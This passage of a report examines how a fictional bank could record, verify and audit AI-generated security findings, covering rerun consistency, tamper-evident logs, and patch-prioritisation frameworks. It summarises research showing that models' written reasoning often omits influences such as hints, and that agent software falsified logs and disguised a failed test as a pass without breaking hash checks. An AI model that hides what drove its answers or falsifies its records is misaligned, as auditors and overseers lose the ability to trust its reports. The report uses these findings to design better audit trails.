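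Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software twice each on a production codebase. Depending on the model, between 35 and 83 per cent of the combined findings from its two runs appeared in both. A reviewer who repeats a scan with one of the less consistent models can therefore expect most of the combined findings to appear in only one run.

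*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that real flaws recur when a model is rerun and false ones don't. The researchers ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small applications and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanner, a competing product. Of the 158 findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that it did not report, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once.

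The contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because a model got credit for matching the scanner if it named the same type of flaw anywhere in the application, while an extra finding counted as repeated only if it gave the same file and line. Agreement between runs also did not distinguish a false finding from one that is probably real. In one application, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could inject database commands, but the function printed the command without running it. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Snyk thinks this one is likely to be real.

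A model's results can be consistent because it misses the same flaws every time. Neef and colleagues gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent, giving the same result in all three rounds 95 per cent of the time, but it also had the most flaws that it never found.

### What five runs are worth

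One run can miss a flaw, and running the scan several times can reduce that risk. If a model finds a given flaw in 40 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that five runs all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. At least one of the five would therefore find it about 92 per cent of the time.

However, 40 per cent is usually an average over many flaws. If the model finds half of the bank's flaws in 80 per cent of runs and never finds the other half, a single run still finds 40 per cent of all flaws on average. Five runs find only about 50 per cent, because repeating the scan doesn't reveal flaws that the model can't detect. If the bank relied on the first calculation for scan B, it would believe that it had missed 8 per cent of the flaws when it had missed half.

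IBM's data show a milder version of this. A typical run reported 55 per cent of the 243 findings, three runs together covered 76 per cent, and five covered 86 per cent. If every finding had the same 55 per cent chance of appearing in each run, three runs would have covered about 91 per cent and five about 98 per cent.

Some flaws don't turn up however many times the model is run. The version of Pillow that IBM scanned contained 21 flaws that became public later. Sixteen never reached the model, mostly because the scanner's earlier, conventional stages didn't check for them, so rerunning the model could not have found them. Of the other five, a typical run reported one and the ten runs together reported four. In the study by Neef and colleagues, all six models missed a flaw in one plugin with all five prompts in all three rounds, a total of 90 attempts.

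The invented bank would therefore do better to vary its runs than to repeat one setup five times. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 underlying flaws across all their configurations, and about one in seven came from a single model. Two runs of even the best configuration covered only 60 per cent. The bank may already use planted flaws to measure its detection rate, and it can also use them to measure how much each additional run contributes.

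### Replay, rerun or independent test

When somebody asks the bank to "reproduce" a result, the request could mean any of three things.

| Standard | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the record | What the model received and returned at the time | A complete record that nobody has altered |
| Rerun for an identical output | That the stored input and model do produce the stored output | The same model, software and type of chip, set up for identical outputs |
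| Re-establish the conclusion by an independent test | Whether the system had the weakness | A copy of the system as it was, and a test that works without the model |

An internal auditor checking whether an analyst reviewed a finding before closing it needs only the replay. An outside assessor checking what a scan covered also needs the replay, but should add an independent test, such as scanning a copy of the target with planted flaws.

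A bank examiner is more interested in how the bank handles thousands of findings than in any single one, and reruns help show this even though their outputs differ. If the bank reruns the model on 100 closed findings and the severity rating changes in 20 of them, the examiner can reasonably ask why the bank relied on a single run to close findings.

Enforcement staff and civil courts have to separate what the bank knew, which the replay shows, from what was true, which an independent test shows. An identical rerun matters mainly if the other side alleges that the bank altered its records, since a preserved model that reproduces the stored text word for word would be strong evidence that the text is genuine. A different output from a rented model would prove very little, because a rerun would often fail to reproduce genuine records too. Courts also apply their own reliability test to technical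 evidence.

Once somebody has confirmed a flaw, an audit doesn't need the same list of findings every time to verify it, although Tenable's advice to keep models out of audits assumes that it does. The invented bank kept the test for finding A along with the unpatched version of the payments service. A reviewer can run that test in two years, when the model that found the flaw may no longer exist, and see the service let a stranger in.

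The reviewer should run the test personally, or at least watch it run, because a result recorded only in a model's output has not been independently verified. Wu and colleagues had their system write patches for 23 findings and check that each attack worked before the patch, failed after it and worked again once the patch was removed. All 23 passed, but the team notes that these results come from the AI agent's own transcript and that the researchers did not rerun the tests themselves.

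Finding C falls in between. If the bank has a backup of the file-transfer server from the day it closed the finding, a tester can show that the flaw was there and what an attacker could have done. The test cannot show whether "low" was a reasonable rating given what the analyst had on the screen, so the bank needs the replay for that.

The record matters most for closed alerts. Suppose the model classified the login at three in the morning as harmless, and an analyst closed the alert without calling the employee. Eight months later, the employee may not remember the login. Rerunning the analysis on the stored data would produce a new assessment, perhaps from a different model. Unless the bank kept the model's original input and the reasons it gave, a reviewer has almost no way to check the decision.

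## What to record and how to show it was not altered

When an analyst closes a finding, nobody knows whether a reviewer will ever ask about it, so the bank has to record each finding as if someone might, while the details are still available. It also needs a way to convince an outsider, perhaps years later, that nobody has altered the record.

### The record for finding C

The table lists what to keep for any AI security finding. The last column shows what the invented bank's file contains for finding C, which an analyst closed on 3 March and attackers exploited in early November.

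| Field | What to keep | The invented bank's entry for finding C |
|---|---|---|
| Target and code version | The exact build examined, its settings and the machines it can reach | Build and settings, but no list of connected machines |
| Model and version | The model requested and the model named in the response | Both, and they match |
| Full prompt and settings | Every instruction and file sent, and every setting | Complete; the prompt includes last year's rating of the server, "low" |
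| Tool calls and results | Each command the agent ran and what came back | 41 commands, all of which only read code or settings |
| Raw output | The whole response, before other software shortens it, and the provider's request number | Complete, with a rating of "low" |
| Verification result | The test and its result, or a note that nobody ran one | "Not tested" |
| Reviewer | The person, and what they saw before forming a view | One analyst, who saw the model's rating first |
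| Decision | The action chosen, the date and any date for another look | Closed on 3 March, with no date for another look |
| Reasons | The reviewer's own reasons, in their own words | "Agree with model" |
| Alternatives considered | Other options, and why the reviewer rejected them | Blank |
| Approvals | Who authorised the decision, and exactly what they authorised | None, because the bank doesn't require approval to close low-rated findings |
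| Later changes | Every correction or reopening, as a new entry beside the old one | None before the attack |

The bank could fill some of these gaps afterwards. For instance, its network records may show which machines the server could reach in March. But nothing can replace the missing reasons, which are the most damaging gap for finding C.

Suppose the server exchanged files with the payments system. The model could not take this into account because the prompt didn't mention it, but the analyst may have known. Closing C may have been a reasonable judgement that turned out badly if the analyst considered the connection and had a good reason to discount it, but it was careless if the analyst never thought about it. "Agree with model" fits either case, and by November the analyst already knows about the attack, which may affect their answer.

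Two sentences would have been enough: "Closed because the firewall blocks every machine except the payments server. Reopen if that rule changes." A reviewer could check whether the rule existed on 3 March and argue that the exception for the payments server was the problem.

Other findings depend on other fields. For finding A, losing the test would hurt most, and for scan B, losing the tool calls.

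Logging formats don't always record an analyst's reasons for a decision. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for AI agents with a field for a person's explanation, but the field appears only when the person intervenes or overrules the agent. If an analyst simply agrees, as with finding C, the log would not include their explanation.

A logged approval may not show that the required permission was given. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, which shows only that the agent's own chat window logged a click. The firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, and that server has none for this email.

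A bank can avoid this problem if a system that the scanning agent doesn't control records each approval and the exact finding and action it covers. Zhao points out that even then, the record doesn't show what the approver understood.

### Why the model's explanation can't fill the gap

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often omits things that influenced the answer, so a bank that files it as the reason for a rating may have an incomplete record.

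Researchers can test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

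The prompt for finding C contained a hint of this kind, last year's rating of "low". Even if the only reason given in the model's explanation is that outsiders can't reach the server, the old rating may have influenced the new one. The bank can test this by running the prompt several times with that line and several times without it. If the rating tends to rise when the line is missing, the old rating probably mattered. The bank can run this test only if it kept the full prompt.

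Some researchers think hint tests make explanations look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint only while checking its final answer, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint had any effect. Its experiments used three fairly small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the models that banks now use.

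*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other evidence in favour of stated reasoning. One study found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models, though it used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. In other experiments, researchers cut the reasoning short, put mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it.

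These results support using a model's explanation as a source of leads that someone can check. They don't show whether a particular explanation is complete, because faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal calculations, but a bank that rents a model normally has no access to those calculations.

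Because the analyst read the model's explanation, the bank should still keep it, labelled "model's explanation". The analyst's own reasons belong in a separate field. If the analyst pastes the model's text there, nobody can tell which parts they checked, which they accepted without checking and which they didn't read.

People also leave things out when they explain their decisions. But the analyst made this decision on the bank's behalf, and a reviewer can question them about it. A reason written on 3 March also can't have been influenced by the attack in November.

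### Hashes, chains and trees

Suppose that after the attack, somebody at the bank replaces "Agree with model" in the file for finding C with a careful paragraph dated 3 March. An ordinary database might keep no trace of the change. A tamper-evident log uses cryptographic hashes to make such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the value for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the value for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 value, or to recover a text from its value unless the text is short or predictable enough to guess.

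If the bank stores a hash of each entry, anyone can recompute it and notice a change to that entry. But somebody who can edit the entry may be able to replace its hash as well, or delete both. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each calculation. If H is the hash function, the value for entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes the entry from 3 March, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in the log. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash in June, before the change, will find in November that the log no longer produces that hash.

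The chain protects much less without a value held outside the bank. An insider who controls the whole log can rewrite the entry and recompute all the hashes after it, and the new chain will pass every check. The insider can also delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that a log run by the organisation "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

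A chain is also awkward to show to outsiders, because checking it from the start means working through every entry. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, solves this. Suppose a log has four entries. E1 is the model's output on finding C and E2 is the analyst's decision to close it. E3 and E4 concern another flaw, which the bank hasn't patched yet. The bank calculates:

- *a* = H(E1), *b* = H(E2), *c* = H(E3) and *d* = H(E4)
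- *ab* = H(*a*, *b*) and *cd* = H(*c*, *d*)
- root = H(*ab*, *cd*)

Suppose an auditor already holds the root. To prove that E2 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor E2 and two hashes, *a* and *cd*. The auditor computes *b* from E2, then *ab* from *a* and *b*, and finally the root from *ab* and *cd*. If the result matches the root the auditor holds, E2 is the entry the bank logged. The auditor learns nothing useful about the unpatched flaw from this process.

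The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. It needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs 3 kilobytes of proof. A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains all of last month's log unchanged, with new entries added at the end.

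### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

The bank can use digital signatures to show who wrote an entry, which hashes can't do. The analyst signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the entry hasn't changed since. But if the logging software holds every analyst's key and signs automatically, the signature shows only that the software signed. Anyone who steals an analyst's key can also sign in that analyst's name.

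A signature alone doesn't prove the date either, because the signer can set the computer's clock to any time. To prove it, the bank sends a hash of the entry to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service never sees the entry itself. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of dating documents with linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta. It combines signatures, outside timestamps and a Merkle log to seal the complete record of an agent's session.

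A timestamp proves that the entry existed by a certain time, but not exactly when it was written. One timestamp on the root covers every entry in the tree. If the invented bank had timestamped its root each night, an insider could have rewritten the analyst's reason on 3 March, before that night's timestamp, without leaving a mismatch, but a change in November would have left one. If a signing key is stolen, timestamps can also show which signatures existed before the theft.

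Someone who controls a private log can keep two versions and show each to a different auditor. Public transparency logs make this much harder to hide because outsiders can compare the versions they see. The best-known system, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. According to *Right to History*, it now protects billions of certificates.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a more general design in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares it to having a document notarised. An organisation signs a statement, such as a vulnerability scan result, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log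 and issues a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

A bank can register just the hash of a scan result and keep the result itself secret, although the log may still reveal when and how often the bank registers something. The design is mainly for software supply chains, but it can carry other kinds of statement. Software also needs an agreed way to communicate with such services. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes one, but it was still a draft in May 2026.

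### Proving knowledge of a flaw without revealing it

An organisation may want to prove that it knew about a flaw on a certain date without describing the flaw in public before it is safe to do so. It can publish a hash of its report, which cryptographers call a commitment, and release the report later. Anyone can then hash the report and check that the two values match.

Carlini and colleagues used commitments in April 2026, when most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. They published hashes of several reports and working attacks and promised to release the documents later. They note that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". An outsider learns what the organisation knew only when it publishes the document.

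By November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 commitments. For each one, Anthropic hashes a document with its fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that the same facts always give the same hash. Its rules for corrections would also suit a bank's log. A withdrawn commitment stays on the ledger with its date. If an outside firm changes a severity rating, the finding's page shows the new rating next to the sealed one. A wrong patch date stays visible and is marked as corrected.

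The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. According to the ledger page, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first published the hash. A sceptical outsider should therefore rely on the earliest independently saved copy of the page.

A ledger also can't show that it is complete, because every hash on it can be valid while an entry is missing. About three weeks after Anthropic's ledger launched, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw Anthropic had already announced. The November version includes it.

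A bank probably wouldn't publish a ledger of its own flaws, but it can send commitments to a timestamping service or an outside auditor. It should add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects the document says "finding C, low" could hash that phrase and check whether the result matches the commitment.

A commitment made for finding A would support the bank's account that it patched the flaw within four days, provided other evidence shows that it did not know about the flaw earlier. Commitments can also count against the bank. One made for finding C would prove that the bank knew about that flaw eight months before the attack.

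### The January 2026 proposal for audit trails

Technical systems often record which model was running, while the approval for it sits in an email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes putting both in one log. In one of its two example cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. Investigators would need to know which version was running, who approved it and whether anyone had changed its instructions.

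The design has three parts. Small programs capture events as they happen, such as the deployment of a model or a change to its settings. A store keeps the events in order and links each one to the previous one with a hash. Auditors use tools to check the chain, reconstruct what happened to one model and export the relevant entries.

People's decisions go into the same log. An approval records that somebody authorised a step, and a risk waiver records an exception from normal controls, with a time limit or other conditions. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each entry names the person responsible, gives their reasons, states what the decision covers and links to supporting documents. For finding C, the bank's procedure accepted "Agree with model", but a waiver of this kind would have required a reason and conditions.

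The prototype is a small open-source Python library. It writes events to a text file and links them into a chain with SHA-256, starting from the fixed word "GENESIS". A command-line tool prompts the user for the details of an approval, waiver or attestation. A function recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

In Ojewale and colleagues' prototype, anyone who can edit the log file can rewrite it from the beginning and produce a chain that passes the check, because the starting word is public and the calculation uses no secret key. A log with its last entries cut off would also pass. Their claim that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log is therefore too strong for the prototype. The wider design allows signatures and outside timestamps, and a bank would need at least the timestamps.

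For live requests, the library stores hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. That wouldn't be enough for a security scan either, because a hash can confirm that a saved response is genuine but can't be used to recover a lost one. To replay finding C, the bank would have to keep the full text elsewhere and link to it.

The paper shows that a team can add such a log with little code, but it doesn't test whether auditors can solve a case with it, whether it works in an organisation's daily use, or whether an attacker could change it unnoticed. Ojewale and colleagues leave user studies and field experiments to future research. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements of speed or storage.

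### IETF drafts for agent logs

Several proposals for agent logs have reached the IETF, but none of those discussed below had become a standard by autumn 2026. Sharif's draft, dated 19 August, expires in February 2027 unless somebody renews or replaces it. It links entries with SHA-256 hashes and makes signatures and outside timestamps optional. It also calls for a record of whether the software wrote each entry before, during or after the action, and requires entries about refused or escalated decisions to come first.

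This order matters when the invented bank patches finding A, because an approval written before the patch is evidence that somebody made a decision, while one written afterwards may only be paperwork. But the software that writes the log also fills in the field that records this order, and a false "before" would break the draft's rules without breaking the hash chain. An outside timestamp on the approval, compared with an independent record of when the patch went live, would be much better evidence.

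*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers agents that hand work to other agents. The draft is meant to link what the user wanted, what each agent was allowed to do and what it did. A bank would need these links if one agent planned scan B and several others carried it out.

An IETF working group is also drafting rules for the identity of AI agents, including a requirement for tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that the minimum fields in the draft's September version include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A security log with the same gap might show that an agent started a scan but not which server it scanned. A bank can borrow fields from these drafts, but it would be wrong to tell an auditor that it follows "the IETF standard for agent logs", because they are still drafts.

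### What an intact log can leave out

None of these methods checks whether an entry was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software that runs an agent, which usually also writes the agent's log. They added a hash chain to one such program and made the program falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed its integrity check in all 28 runs.

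Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete and orderly.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record was altered. When researchers altered 115 records in one place each, the AI reader that best told altered records from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered versions and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 and 10 per cent respectively. The AI readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words.

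A second, independent log worked much better. The researchers recorded all traffic between the agent software and the model, every program the agent started, and every file that changed. A script then compared this log with the agent's own record to find missing and invented entries. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so the results may not hold for scans that run for days.

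Recording both the model traffic and the programs matters because the agent software could give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The record of model traffic contained the false result, but the record of programs showed that the test had failed, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

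Zhao proves more generally that a log alone cannot show that nothing is missing from it. Suppose the invented bank claims that an analyst reviewed every finding before it was closed, and its log contains 3,000 reviewed closures. Those may be all the closures, or a script may have closed one more finding without reviewing or logging it. The log would be identical either way, so no check that uses only the log can confirm the claim. One proven exception would refute it, but confirming it requires independent evidence that no closure is missing.

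For the bank, that evidence could come from the scanner's list of findings, provided neither the analysts nor the closing script can edit it. An auditor would match each finding on the list to a review or an open case, then match each review back to the list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so a bank that buys such a product still has to do this matching itself.

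### Secrets in the log and copies at the provider

A complete record could help an attacker even more than a list of unpatched flaws. The prompt for a scan may include private source code or a password left in a settings file, and the output may explain how to carry out an attack. Ojewale and colleagues recommend limiting sensitive content and preferring summary data to full text, which is sensible for a customer chatbot but would make it impossible to replay finding C. A better compromise is to encrypt the full text, restrict who can read it, log each access, and keep only hashes in the tamper-evident log.

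This arrangement also makes deletion possible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that removes encrypted contents at the end of their retention period but keeps the chained entries, so the chain still passes its check. But if the bank deletes the text of finding C after six months, no one in November can recover what the analyst saw from the remaining hash.

The model's provider may hold another copy, which can be valuable because the bank can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that each matched their own independent log exactly. They found the copies using each response's identification number, so the record for finding C should include that number.

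A bank shouldn't count on the provider still having a copy of the AI's full response, because retention depends on the provider, the contract and the customer's settings. A security team has good reason to choose the shortest retention period, or no storage at all, to protect the bank's source code. That setting may leave the bank without a complete copy unless its own software saves the response as it arrives. Scanning products can cause the same loss if they keep only a summary and leave the full text with the provider.

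Retention laws and legal duties to preserve evidence may override these settings, but they can't restore deleted text. If the invented bank's provider deletes stored responses after 30 days, the provider's copy of finding C would disappear in early April, seven months before the attack. The bank would then need its own saved copy, and a hash timestamped in March to show that the copy had not been altered since then.

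## Deciding to patch, wait or not escalate

Even a perfect record of finding C would show a poor decision, because nobody appears to have asked how likely an attack was or what it would cost the bank. Public tools can help answer those questions, but they work best for flaws that are already widely known.

### Scores, lists and a decision tree

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low, and scores of 9 or more are critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only base scores, which describe the flaw itself, and leaves each organisation to work out what the flaw could do on its own systems.

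The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone somewhere will observe an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by the system's builders at Empirical Security, argues that prioritizing by severity alone wastes effort, because a team that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more has to fix over half of all published flaws. On the company's measure of accuracy, where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514.

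A low EPSS score can be a weaker justification for accepting a risk than it seems. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a security officer who accepts the risk of a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.4 because its EPSS score is 1 per cent. If the flaw stays open for eight months and the score doesn't change, the chance of at least one attempt somewhere rises to about 8 per cent, though that figure covers attempts on any system, not just the officer's.

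The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example tree for organisations that install patches. The user answers four questions: whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

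- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** act during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** act at once, and stop normal operations if necessary.

The invented bank wrote both its payments service and its file-transfer software, so neither finding A nor finding C has a CVE number.

| Tool | Finding A | Finding C |
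|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.1 (critical), if a stranger could read and change data but not stop the service | Low, if the analyst accepts the model's rating |
| EPSS | No score | No score |
| CISA's exploited list | Not listed | Not listed |
| SSVC | Out-of-cycle or scheduled, depending on the harm | Defer or scheduled, depending on what the server connects to |

For finding A, the bank knows of no attacks, anyone on the internet can reach the service, and an attacker could automate the break-in. The tree then gives "out-of-cycle" if the harm is "very high", for instance if the bank could no longer function, and "scheduled" otherwise. Patching within four days therefore fits the tree only if the bank judged the harm very high, and the file should include that judgement.

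For finding C, an analyst who assumes the server is isolated and holds little of value would answer "small" exposure, no automation and "low" harm, which gives "defer". If the server exchanges files with the payments system, better answers are "controlled" exposure and at least "medium" harm, which gives "scheduled". With that decision, the bank would have fixed C during regular maintenance, probably long before November.

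Exposure is easy to underrate. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), rules for companies that sell cloud services to the US government, bases exposure on whether data from the internet can reach a system, even if nobody outside can connect to it directly. For example, a file that a customer uploads to the bank's website could carry an attack to an internal file-transfer server.

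### A flaw that nobody else knows about

In a critique of an earlier version of EPSS, CERT/CC (2022) pointed out that the system can score only flaws with a CVE number. That excludes unpublished flaws and most configuration mistakes, which are what an AI model is likely to find in a bank's private systems. A missing score does not mean that exploitation is unlikely, so a bank that sorts its findings by EPSS needs a separate procedure for unscored ones.

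SSVC can handle an unpublished flaw, but its question about exploitation becomes much less informative. For a well-known flaw, "no evidence of exploitation" may mean that thousands of defenders looked for attacks and saw none, but for finding C it means that nobody looked. The answer still strongly affects the outcome. Of the 24 combinations in CERT/CC's table with no known exploitation, 18 lead to "scheduled", five to "defer", one to "out-of-cycle" and none to "immediate".

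Some banks may prefer to assume by default that a vulnerability is being exploited or soon will be. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms share information about threats, recommends this in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). But active exploitation never leads to "defer" in CERT/CC's table, so a bank that recorded active exploitation for thousands of findings would have to schedule work on all of them.

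A practical compromise is to run the tree with both answers and record both outcomes. With very high harm, finding A moves from "out-of-cycle" to "immediate", so somebody senior should decide how quickly to act. Finding C, with controlled exposure, no automation and medium harm, stays at "scheduled" either way. The analyst misjudged C by overlooking the server's connections, and no forecast of attackers' behaviour would have corrected that. The bank can also search its own logs for signs that somebody has already used the flaw.

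### Recording why the bank did nothing

Software suppliers use a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to tell customers why a known flaw does not affect a product. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five standard reasons, which a bank can use for its own findings. The last column suggests evidence that a reviewer could check.

| VEX reason | Meaning | Evidence to keep |
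|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the flawed component | A list of everything in the installed build |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the flawed code | The exact version, or an inspection of the compiled program |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The flawed code is there, but the product never runs it | A trace of what the program calls, and a check that an attacker can't divert it |
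| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker can't exploit the code without using another flaw | A failed attack test, and a list of other open flaws nearby |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protections block the attack, and neither attackers nor users can switch them off | A test of the attack against the complete product |

The analyst would have misused the last of these reasons if they had closed finding C with it because a firewall blocks every machine except the payments server. CISA's example is a device with a built-in firewall that its user can't change, whereas the bank's own staff can change their firewall at any time. CERT/CC similarly notes that firewall rules protect a system only until someone changes them. Finding C does affect the server, and the bank has only made the flaw harder to reach.

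CISA describes VEX statements as assertions that a reader may accept or reject, and its guidance does not cover chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks. That is a serious limit for a bank whose model is good at combining minor flaws. FedRAMP handles this better in its rules, where it asks providers to consider how a new flaw interacts with ones they have already found.

If a test suggests that a finding is false, the bank should record that separately and include the test. VEX also has a status, "under investigation", for findings that are still unresolved. An analyst who is short of time can use it and set a date to review the finding again, which is more honest than closing it.

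### What a risk acceptance should contain

Finding C needed either a fix or a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to leave a known weakness in place for a stated time. The bank could have written the risk acceptance on 3 March.

| Element | Entry for finding C |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of payments, who answers for losses there and can pay for a fix |
| Reason | The bank plans to replace the file-transfer software in May |
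| Interim protection | A firewall blocks every machine except the payments server; engineers tested it on 3 March, and software checks the rule every night |
| Expiry date | 1 June |
| Triggers for reopening | The firewall rule changes, a scan finds another flaw on either server, logs show suspicious activity, or the replacement is late |

The owner should be someone who would bear the consequences, because an analyst with a long queue has an incentive to accept a risk that falls on another department. If the head of payments had been named as the owner, they would probably also have asked why the payments server could still reach the flaw.

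An expiry date matters because circumstances change without anyone telling the security team. If the replacement had slipped, the acceptance would have expired on 1 June, five months before the attack. Renewal should require a new test of the interim protection, or the date will become a formality.

FedRAMP's rules set an outer limit of this kind. A cloud provider that has not fully fixed or mitigated a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it must label it an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why in its reports. If those rules had covered finding C, the bank would have had to do this by 11 September. However, the required fields don't include an owner or an expiry date, so a bank that copied them would have an incomplete record of its acceptance.

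FS-ISAC wants banks to eliminate long-standing exceptions wherever a patch exists, and warns them not to assume that other protections are enough. This is good advice for the many exceptions that remain only because nobody has reviewed them since. It would go too far as an absolute rule, because some patches break systems a bank cannot do without.

### Declining to escalate

If an analyst doesn't escalate a finding, the head of payments can't order a fix and the executive who signs New York's annual certification can't take the flaw into account, because neither knows about it. The decision not to escalate therefore needs its own evidence, even if the decision not to patch was sound.

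The invented bank lets analysts close low-rated findings without approval, so the model's rating determined whether anyone senior would see finding C. A safer rule would require escalation when the flawed system can reach payments or customer data, when connected machines have several open flaws, or when someone may already have exploited the flaw. An analyst who does not escalate a finding would record which of these conditions they checked and what they found.

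The 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer, shows how much failing to escalate an alert can matter. Attackers entered Target's network with a refrigeration contractor's login and installed software that copied card details at the tills. According to a 2014 investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek, monitoring software from the security company FireEye flagged the attackers' programs on 30 November and again on 2 December. Staff in Bangalore alerted Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. Target began to investigate in earnest only after the Department of Justice contacted it in mid-December. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million people.

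Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and concluded that it did not need immediate follow-up. That could have been a reasonable judgment about one alert among many, depending on how common similar alerts were and what the team checked before moving on.

### Whether reviewers correct the model or approve its verdicts

Target's staff had only an alarm to interpret. Analysts today often also get a verdict and a fluent explanation, and the best experiment on security staff suggests that these additions make them worse at noticing a missed attack.

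In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and explanations, 52 to work without AI, and 59 to receive the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes and gave them plausible explanations.

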